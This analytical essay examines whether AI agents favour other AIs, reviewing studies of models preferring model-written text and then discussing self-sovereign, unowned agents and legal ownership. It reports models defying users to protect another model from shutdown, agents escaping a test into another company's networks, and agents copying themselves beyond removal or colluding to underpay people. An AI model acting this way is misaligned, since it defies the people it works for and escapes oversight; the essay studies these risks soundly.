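A model could side with other models for several reasons. It may prefer a style of writing that models share. It may respond to a label such as "AI" or "human", whatever the text is like. Or it may have a stake in other AIs, in that it cares how they fare and would give something up to help them. Only a stake would amount to the class interest that the objection denies. Swapping the labels on two texts helps to separate the first two reasons, because a model that responds to style will choose the same text again, while one that responds to the label will switch.

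### Two descriptions of the same product

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the model descriptions and made the choices.

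GPT-4 first reduced each human-written product description to a list of features without any sales talk, and the models wrote their own versions from that list so that the content would be equal. For papers, the models wrote an abstract from the full text, about as long as the original abstract. The film summaries were less well matched, because the models received only each film's title and year.

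A model that prefers model-written text isn't necessarily biased, since the text may be better. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice without knowing which texts a model had written. They counted as bias only how much more often the models chose model-written text than the research assistants did.

| Model-written text | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
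|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap between the models' preferences and people's is widest for products. People mostly preferred the human-written descriptions, while the models chose GPT-4's almost nine times in ten. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so only part of the models' preference for those counts as bias. The models showed no bias towards GPT-3.5's film summaries. The figures for people are rough, because only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and they may not choose as real shoppers would.

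The order of the two descriptions also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 picked whichever product came first 73 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this habit can't create a preference for model-written text, but it can hide one. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item automatically in 80 percent of cases and, in the other 20 percent, picks the model-written one nine times in ten. Its overall rate is

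0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

So it appears to favour model-written text only 58 percent of the time, although the rate is 90 percent whenever the content decides.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that this happened in practice. In the runs that recorded positions, order alone typically decided the choice for about 40 percent of items. Llama chose its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time overall, but 83 percent when Żatuchin removed the pairs that order had decided.

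### What the models may be reacting to

These descriptions were unlabelled, so labels can't explain the results. A model might still recognise its own writing and favour it. Żatuchin checked whether each model chose its own text more often than expected, given how often all the models chose that text and how often that model chose model-written text in general. The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and was unlikely to be more than about 4 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges a business interest in whether models share the same preferences.

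People who write their own adverts are worse off if models favour all model-written prose than if each model favours only its own. When the preference is shared, a seller who uses any good model has an advantage over them with every buyer's agent. If each model favoured only its own prose, a seller who used one company's model would do badly with buyers who used another's, and the rivalry would be between brands of software.

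Still, models can prefer the kind of text that models write without favouring other models as such. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words are easy for a model to predict, regardless of who had written it. If that explains the preference, a person who wrote equally predictable text would get the same advantage.

A published letter questioned whether the experiment was about identity. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that the models might be reacting to "stylistic regularities" in AI writing. They argued that this harms people just as much, because the agent still treats an advert's style as evidence about the product. They are right about the harm, but a reaction to style doesn't show that the models are loyal to other AIs or share a class interest with them.

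Another possible cause is that the models mark down writers from disadvantaged groups. Human writing sometimes reveals the writer's class, ethnicity or nationality, while model-written text rarely does. This explanation would fit the reduction better, because the models would be passing on an old prejudice of some people against others. Laurito and colleagues suspect that it accounts for part of the effect, but their data cannot separate it from a general bias against human prose.

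The models in this experiment are several generations old. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three recent ones, though with a different design. In one part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave 90 model-written texts marks out of 10. On unlabelled texts, Sol gave its own family's writing 0.34 points more than expected, given how strictly Sol marked in general and how good the writer was overall. Argon gave its own family's writing 0.55 points more than expected, while Sonnet gave its own family's writing 0.28 points less.

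Two of the three therefore seem to prefer their own family's writing, a preference Żatuchin didn't find in the older models. A seller dealing with agents like these would want to know which model the buyer was using. Models wrote all 90 texts, so Popov's results don't show whether recent models still prefer model-written text to human writing as strongly as GPT-4 did.

### Résumés

Hiring raises the same problem with more at stake. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. A model then chose between two summaries of the same candidate.

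Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the alternative, after adjusting for differences in writing quality. Self-preference against human-written summaries ranged from 67 to 82 percent across the major models. A score of 82 percent means a model picks its own summary 91 percent of the time and the person's 9 percent. They adjusted for quality using features of the text such as length, tone and sentence structure, and in a separate check they used the judgments of 18 human readers.

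The term "self-preference" may be misleading for some of these models. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human-written summaries, but it did not consistently prefer its own summaries to those of other models. This pattern looks more like the shared taste in Żatuchin's analysis. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries, by 69 percent against Llama 3.3 and 28 percent against GPT-4o.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give another reason to doubt that models favour their own work. They re-examined tests in which a model had preferred its own answer to a better one. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model and asked the first model to judge again. If it still chose the poor answer, the question was probably too hard for it to judge, and authorship had little to do with the mistake. On average, such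 errors accounted for about 90 percent of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test résumés, but the same substitution would show whether a hiring model favours its own summaries or model-written summaries in general.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The disadvantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

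Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for 20 interviews, and half of them use the employer's model. Without bias, each half would get about 10 interviews. With a 60 percent advantage, the model's users would get about 12 and the others about 8. With a 23 percent advantage, the split would be about 11 to 9.

Each interview that one applicant loses goes to another, so the reduction holds in the sense that some people gain what others lose. But the model works for the employer, who gains nothing from the bias and may miss a stronger candidate because of it. The bias is therefore hard to describe as the employer's advantage over rejected applicants.

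The employer can also reduce the bias against human-written résumés. Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. They also tried a majority vote that included smaller models, which are less able to recognise their own writing. These fixes cut the bias by 17 to 63 percent across the models they tested, and in many cases by more than half.

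An employer who removes a bias towards model-written prose gets a better shortlist and gives up nothing, unlike a principal who tells an agent to be fair under a class convention. Competition should therefore work against this bias if employers notice it. They may not, because they rarely look closely at applicants the software has screened out. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents similarly didn't notice that they got worse deals.

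### When models see a label

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found that the label "AI-generated" made models like a text less, the opposite of what one would expect if models had a stake in AIs. They took 30 retellings from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. 556 people and 13 models judged which of two versions better matched a given style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that swapped the human and AI authors.

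| Labels | People choosing the AI's version | Models choosing the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were the same in every row. Labelling the AI's version as human instead of correctly raised its share by 34.3 percentage points among models and 13.7 points among people. The labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", which don't mention Queneau or GPT-4, produced a similar effect. Haverals and Martin think the models learned a human prejudice against machine-made art during training and amplified it.

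Without labels, the models split almost evenly between human and model-written prose. This seems to conflict with Laurito and colleagues' results, but the tasks were quite different. A celebrated author's prose is harder to beat than the average product description, and the judges had to match a named style instead of choosing something to buy. Models may prefer model-written prose much more strongly in adverts than in literature.

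The recent models in Popov's study also favoured human labels on model-written texts, but only slightly. A text scored 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10 higher when its file name contained a person's name rather than an AI's. The results were less consistent for four texts that Popov had written without AI help. On average, Sonnet gave these texts higher marks when the file name credited an AI, while Sol and Argon gave them lower marks. The effects also varied from text to text and sometimes changed direction.

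A preference for human authors may not carry over to decisions with money at stake. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm to do each of 27 tasks. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

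The models then saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, and had to bet on which would do better next. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The algorithm had the better record in half of the trials, so a good judge would have backed it about half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models backed the algorithm 70 percent of the time. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53 percent of trials and the human in 35 percent, with no clear choice in the rest.

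The models gave the algorithm lower trust ratings when Bo and colleagues described it as an "LLM agent" than when they described it as a plain algorithm, even though the first description made it sound more like the models themselves. This suggests that the models' bets did not come from loyalty to machines. A general belief that algorithms forecast better than people would explain the bets just as well. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on such a model would lose money whenever it bet on the weaker forecaster, and the algorithm would gain nothing.

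Models also seem to overrate AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to predict salaries for real jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent. This might lead a student to choose the wrong degree, but it doesn't favour an AI over a person, since the higher salary would go to a human.

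### When the other group is human

In markets, agents have to divide money as well as judge texts. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 agents into two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, and giving more to one recipient always meant giving less to the other.

Wang and colleagues found that agents favoured members of their own group when both groups consisted of agents. When the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human, the agents stopped favouring their own group and chose options near the middle. The favouritism could return when the agents were unsure whether the others were really human.

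The agents responded to the label of group membership, rather than that of being an AI. If they had favoured AIs as such, they should have become less generous when the other group turned out to be human. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the models have picked up favouritism towards their own group from human writing but have also learned to treat humans well, which restrains this favouritism when they believe they are dealing with a human.

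There is other evidence for the first habit. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been further trained as assistants favoured their own group and disparaged others, as did some of those that had. Agents in Chen's experiments also favoured groups with arbitrary names, especially after seeing others do so.

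The restraint towards humans could matter in a market, because an agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person. A marketplace might hide which sellers are human in order to weaken a class convention. If agents could still see another group boundary, such as who belonged to a particular platform, people might lose the protection of this restraint. To avoid that, the marketplace would need to hide both kinds of label.

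*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, provides the best evidence that models care what happens to other AIs. It reports that leading models went against users' instructions in order to protect another model from being shut down, although nobody had told them to protect it. Protecting one particular model is narrower than favouring AIs as a class. But if a buyer's agent overpaid by $200 to save the seller's agent from being replaced, its motive would be concern for another AI. The seller would still receive the $200, so the discrimination would reduce to a conflict between people in terms of who gains, but neither the buyer's wishes nor the seller's would explain the price.

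### Who gains from a well-written advert

An agent's preference for a certain writing style can be enough to hurt the buyer it represents. Suppose two people each offer a used car for $9,500, and each car is worth $9,000 to its owner. The first car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and the second is worth $9,800. The first owner writes their own advert, and the second has a model write it. The buyer's agent chooses the second car because it prefers the model's prose.

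| | Gain if the agent buys the better car | Gain if it buys the worse car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $500 | $300 | −$200 |
| Owner of the better car | $500 | $0 | −$500 |
| Owner of the worse car | $0 | $500 | +$500 |
| Total | $1,000 | $800 | −$200 |

The $500 that one seller loses goes to the other. Nobody gains the $200 that the buyer loses, because the buyer has paid the same price for a car that is worth less to them. All the money in the sale reaches people, so the pass-through share is 1, but people are still $200 worse off in total.

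Neither the buyer nor the successful seller asked for this. The buyer wanted the better car, and the seller wanted a decent advert and may not have known how agents react to one. The agent falls short of individual alignment because it ranks the cars differently from its principal, the buyer. But unlike the flight assistant that steered passengers towards sponsors, it doesn't serve a hidden second principal.

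It is unclear how often buyers would suffer such losses. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, both descriptions were of the same item, so a buyer would have lost nothing if the agent chose the model's version. A buyer loses only if the agent picks a worse product because it prefers how the description is written, and the experiment did not test how much worse a product could be and still be chosen.

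#### A tax on writing without a model

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways the bias could affect an economy. In the more conservative one, AIs remain assistants, and people have to pay a "gate tax", the cost of using a model to get their offers past other people's models.

Suppose two owners are selling identical cars, and whoever makes the sale gains $500. A model will write an advert for $20. If only one owner uses it, the buyer's agent picks that owner's car 89 percent of the time, the rate at which models chose GPT-4's product descriptions. Otherwise each owner has an even chance. The average gains, with the first owner's first, are these:

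| | Second owner writes in person | Second owner uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| First owner writes in person | $250, $250 | $55, $425 |
| First owner uses a model | $425, $55 | $230, $230 |

Each owner is better off paying for the model whatever the other does, so both pay. They end up with $230 each instead of $250, and the company that supplies the model collects $40. If only one owner pays, the other loses $195 on average, of which $175 goes to the rival and $20 to the company.

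This fits the reduction well, at least as a claim about who gains. The company may not have wanted the bias, but it now has less reason to remove it.

A real advert might cost a few cents or nothing, and then the tax would be small for anyone willing to use a model. But sellers with a free model might still be at a disadvantage. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 89 percent of the time, but chose GPT-3.5's only 66 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues point out that losses can build up, since people who lose sales or jobs have less money for better tools.

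#### Markets with closed access

Their more speculative scenario removes this way out. AI agents, or companies built around their own AI models, keep the strongest models to themselves, and people can't buy access at any price. The agents gradually come to trade mostly with one another. Ben could escape a convention against unaided people by getting an agent, but in this scenario he couldn't get one as good as the agents he was competing against.

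The shared preferences that Żatuchin found make it less likely that people will be completely excluded. If agents favour the prose of any reasonably good model, people can use a public one to have their submissions considered. They would still be at a disadvantage if agents preferred the prose of private models by as much as GPT-4's descriptions outperformed GPT-3.5's.

Whether this scenario reduces to conflict between people depends on who owns the agents. If companies own them, shareholders gain what everyone else loses, and the conflict is between people who own the best models and people who can't use them. If the agents trade for themselves and keep the proceeds, there may be no person who gains.

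## Agents that no person owns or directs

Suppose the agent that buys the car is working for itself. It pays the owner $9,300, resells the car for $10,000 and spends the $700 profit on the servers it runs on. The owner still gets $200 less than an AI agent would have got in the same position. But no human buyer saves that $200, so it is hard to say which person has gained an advantage over the owner.

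An unowned agent has no person who directs it, is responsible for it or receives its gains. Other agents may lack a person in only one or two of these roles, and whether their bias reduces to a conflict between people depends on which roles are unfilled.

### Four ways an agent can lack an owner

Some agents seem unowned only because their owners are hiding. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) considers an automated tax-filing service that pays no tax because nobody can tell who owns it. If its owner secretly collects the profits, the pass-through share f is 1. Discrimination by the service then still reduces to conflict between people, although a customer with a complaint can't identify anyone to sue.

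An owner can also stop directing an agent. Fagan gives the example of a program that compiles a newsletter, emails it to subscribers and charges them for it. If the records of who owned the program disappeared, it would keep publishing and collecting fees. An owner who has merely lost interest still benefits from the fees. If the owner has died and nobody else can open the account, the fees accumulate without benefiting anyone.

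Someone might also deliberately release an agent and give up control of it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer could handle the money if such an agent copies itself. If each copy keeps all its revenue, the developer gets nothing. If the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can take the profits and can restrain the copies by withdrawing their funds. In the third arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and pays the developer part of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. If they are right, early agents of this kind will still make money for their developers.

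Finally, an agent may spend its earnings on its own running costs, which it pays to a hosting company. Most of this money covers electricity, chips and staff time that could have served someone else, so only the company's profit is a gain. If profit makes up 30 percent of the price, f is 0.3, and if the company just breaks even, f is 0.

| Why the agent seems unowned | Who directs it | Who benefits |
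|---|---|---|
| Its owner is hiding | The owner | The owner |
| Its owner has stopped directing it | Nobody | The owner, if the money still arrives |
| Someone released it on purpose | Nobody, unless the developer controls its money | The developer, or nobody |
| It spends its earnings on itself | Possibly nobody | The hosting company, if it makes a profit |

The cases can overlap, because an agent that someone released on purpose may also spend everything it earns on itself, like the one that bought the car.

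### What people lose

By the earlier formula, −20(1 − f), people lose 20 units, or $200 on the car, each time an unowned agent with an f of 0 meets an unaided person. If the agent's hosting company makes a 30 percent profit, f is 0.3 and people lose 14 units.

Now suppose a share u of agents are unowned and pass nothing on, while the rest are faithful delegates that pass on everything. The average f is 1 − u, and the average loss per meeting is

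20(1 − (1 − u)) = 20u

People lose an average of $2 per car sale if 1 percent of agents are unowned, $20 if 10 percent are, and $100 if 50 percent are.

When Ben gets an agent of his own, people as a whole also gain if the agent he faces is unowned, because he gains 20 units and no person loses them. When he faced Anna's agent, the 20 units came from Anna, so people as a whole were no better off.

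The formula counts only the loss caused by the convention. Even if an unowned agent splits the pie evenly, 50 units go to no person. If the agent outbid a human buyer who would have kept that half, people lose 50 units even without bias, and the convention raises the loss to 70. If there was no other buyer, the seller is still better off with 30 units than with no sale. Whether unowned agents replace human traders or add to them could therefore matter more than whether they are biased.

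Unowned agents could also make the convention harder to end. Suppose every principal told their agent to claim only 50 from people, while the unowned agents went on claiming 70. A person who can't tell the two kinds apart still does better to give way if u, the share of agents that are unowned, is above the earlier 40 percent threshold. The principals could not then end the convention, even if they all kept their agents' claims fair. People could still end it if enough of them refused to give way, because an unowned agent that needs income has as much reason as any other to avoid failed sales.

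### How close such agents are

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by earning and spending its own resources, without ongoing human participation. They describe a progression that starts with today's ordinary agents, which depend on a sponsor who can end them by cutting off their accounts. An agent that covers its own costs no longer needs a sponsor's money, but its host can still shut it down. If it can also set up copies elsewhere faster than others remove them, no single host can end it. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its methods when markets or platform rules change.

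An agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. They also cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that earned roughly $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. These were different systems, and even a single system with that cost and that revenue would have a thin margin.

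Benchmarks suggest that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but most test tasks in isolation. An independent agent would have to keep finding work while platforms tried to exclude automated accounts, and it would have to avoid being swindled.

Some projects have achieved parts of this. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. The chatbot secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and supporters launched a cryptocurrency linked to it that briefly reached a value of $1 billion. A chatbot can evidently attract money, but this money came from an investor and speculators, and the chatbot had a well-known creator.

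Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, comes closer to having agents that nobody directs. Its agents raise money by issuing digital tokens and can create more agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the person who launches an agent cannot control or stop it alone. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on novelty tokens for income, which leaves them vulnerable to changes in platforms' policies.

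A more recent project, Automaton, has the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing" (quoted in COAI Research's *Position*). In an interview covered by TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the project's founder said that thousands of Automaton agents were running in February 2026 and that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This suggests that the agents spend quickly, but it doesn't show that they earn enough to keep running.

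Paying for things is becoming easier for AI agents. Faisal (2026) reported in *Solana Launches solana.ai, Letting AI Agents Trade, Pay and Buy Compute* that the cryptocurrency network Solana launched a platform in November 2026 where agents can trade and buy computing power without a person approving every step. But an agent with a wallet can still belong to someone, just as an employee with a company credit card still works for the company.

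Agents can also escape their owner's direction without becoming independent. The newsletter Hyperdimensional discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. In the newsletter's terms, the agents were rogue but not sovereign, because they still ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could have switched them off.

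Everything beyond this is a forecast. Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. The essay in Hyperdimensional calls them inevitable, and its author reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents. The essay does not estimate how many there will be, because operating independently may not be very profitable for an agent.

None of these examples is an agent that earns its income by bargaining with ordinary people and that no person owns or directs. In the used-car market, u is probably close to zero now, and so is the loss of 20u. One reason u might grow, according to Fagan, is that an agent whose income is untaxed has lower costs than a competitor that pays tax.

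### Whether the law can supply an owner

A defender of the reduction can reply that the law will always hold someone responsible. In an overview of American law, the law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that accountability for an agent's actions generally falls on the people and companies behind it.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. When legislators debated the bill that became this law, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reported no examples of anyone using the defence successfully, and gave Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt.

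A victim still has to find a defendant. Qu and colleagues point out that this gets harder as an agent changes its behaviour and copies itself, because its actions may have less and less to do with what any developer designed. Contracts could also be hard to enforce. Baker McKenzie describes a federal law under which a contract made by a program can be valid, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If an unowned agent agreed to buy the car and then failed to pay, the car's owner might have nobody to enforce the contract against.

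The California law also does not make every loss a legal wrong. An owner who accepts $9,300 for a car has made an ordinary sale, and a court would not normally award the owner $200 just because an AI agent would have bargained better.

Even if a court awarded compensation, people's total loss would stay the same. Suppose it ordered the agent's developer to pay the owner $200. The loss would move from the owner to the developer, but the agent would keep its winnings, so people would still be $200 poorer in total. Only taking the money from the agent would change that. Qu and colleagues suggest rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds, while those who enable or profit from its release remain liable. The threat of liability might also deter developers from releasing such agents, but it gives them no control over agents already running.

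#### Giving the agent a new owner

Fagan would have the law assign an owner to every agent. When an agent's origin is traceable, he would apply accession, the rule by which a newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In his example, a company called Parent tells its AI to find gaps between existing patents and make a profit. Without asking, the AI sets up a second business based on what it finds and keeps the proceeds. Fagan argues that the second business should belong to Parent, partly because companies would invest less in useful AI if they could lose its output this way.

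The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, suggests instead that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. But he warns that this could encourage people to renounce ownership of their AIs and keep using their services tax-free. Those people would still benefit, so discrimination by their AIs would still reduce to conflict between people, as it would if an owner were hiding.

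Fagan would assign ownership of an agent that nobody can trace according to where it runs. If it is on a server that only one company uses, that company would own it. If it is on a large public cloud, he proposes first possession, the rule for wild animals, under which the agent belongs to whoever first brings it under control. Governments or charities could offer a bounty when an agent is worth less than it costs to capture. Fagan sees no point in making the government the automatic owner, because it could not control an agent it had not captured.

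Suppose an unowned agent has bought 50 cars from unaided people, paid each seller $200 less than an even split would have given them, and saved the resulting $10,000. Carla then captures the agent and becomes its owner. A person now has the money, so f for those savings rises from 0 to 1. But Carla had no part in the 50 sales and was not in conflict with the sellers when they were underpaid. If she keeps the agent trading, its future bargains will be between her and the people it deals with, and the reduction to conflict between people will apply to those bargains.

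Under first possession, an agent again has an owner, a beneficiary and someone to give it orders, but only after someone captures it. Accession can give it a legal owner sooner, but an owner who can't access the agent's code or wallet is responsible for it without benefiting from it or controlling it.

#### Companies that AIs run

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to register publicly, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace an action to the company and then to its owners. Like shareholders, the owners would normally risk only what they had invested, with exceptions for cases such as fraud.

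Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans responsible is not enough, because no owner can watch every decision an agent makes. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The company may deserve some of the blame, but the law also has to be able to punish the employee. An AI has no body to imprison, but it needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a court could deter it by taking the A-corp's assets, even if the AI isn't conscious and can't feel fear.

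A-corps would mostly restore the benefit to people, since their owners could take the profits as dividends. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might sometimes pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. If those goals were of no use to any person, f would fall below 1.

An A-corp has owners, but it is designed so that they don't have to direct it. Owners who disliked how it treated unaided people could dissolve it, but like inattentive owners of any company, they might never find out.

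The proposal also does little about agents that already have no owner. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and consider requiring businesses to refuse agents without A-corp credentials. This would reduce u by keeping unowned agents out of most legitimate trade, but it wouldn't give them owners.

### Interests that unowned agents might share

Agents that faithfully represent a principal have no reason to side with one another, because each serves its own principal. That argument doesn't apply to agents without principals. If such agents pursue their own goals, or goals that a developer gave them before giving up control of them, they may share some interests.

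Agents that no person owns or directs might share an interest in computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent needs resources whatever its goal, especially computing power, because it cannot run without it. But this shared need can make agents rivals, because one agent cannot use a server that another has rented, and more demand raises the price for both. The essay in Hyperdimensional predicts that agents doing online odd jobs will undercut one another until the work barely pays for their running costs. This fits Barnett's view that AIs are more likely to compete than to unite.

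Legal standing is different, because one agent can have it without leaving less for the others. Arbel and colleagues count legal rights among the resources that agents need. A rule that let unowned agents hold property or enforce contracts would help all of them, whatever their goals. Faithful delegates would have less use for it, since their principals can already do these things. So legal standing could be a class interest of unowned agents, though not of AIs in general.

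A shared desire for legal rights would not obviously make these agents treat people worse. Workers who all want the right to vote still compete for jobs, and agents that all want legal standing could still bargain hard with one another. Since humans make the laws, the agents might even have a reason to treat people well.

Penalties could create a shared interest too. Hyperdimensional considers a system that would blacklist every independent copy of a model if enough copies committed crimes, which would give each copy a stake in the others' good behaviour. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that profit from trade to help defend the legal order against AIs that threaten it. In both cases, agents would side with people against other agents.

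A shared interest is also not enough to make a group act. Suppose 1,000 unowned agents would each gain $50 if a marketplace stopped requiring every trader to have a human account holder, and a successful campaign would cost $10,000, or $10 each. An agent that kept its $10 would still gain $50 if the campaign succeeded, and its contribution would hardly affect the outcome. If all the agents reasoned this way, there would be no campaign. Unaided people face the same difficulty when they try to refuse to accept less than half.

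To overcome free-riding, unowned agents would need to recognise one another, agree on a plan and penalise those that didn't contribute, for instance by refusing to trade with them. An "AI" label wouldn't be enough for them to recognise one another, because it doesn't distinguish an unowned agent from one acting for somebody.

Copies of one model might cooperate without the threat of punishment. If each copy concluded that the others would decide as it did, it would compare everyone paying with nobody paying, and it would be $40 better off if everyone paid. This requires the copies to reason that way and to have compatible goals. If they did, unowned copies of a single model would be the group best placed to act together.

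Copies of an agent that no person owns could also coordinate to hold down the prices they pay to people. Unlike a cartel of car dealers' agents, they would keep the proceeds, and no person could order them to stop. They would also need a reason to underpay people in particular, since they could coordinate against sellers who have agents as well as those who don't.
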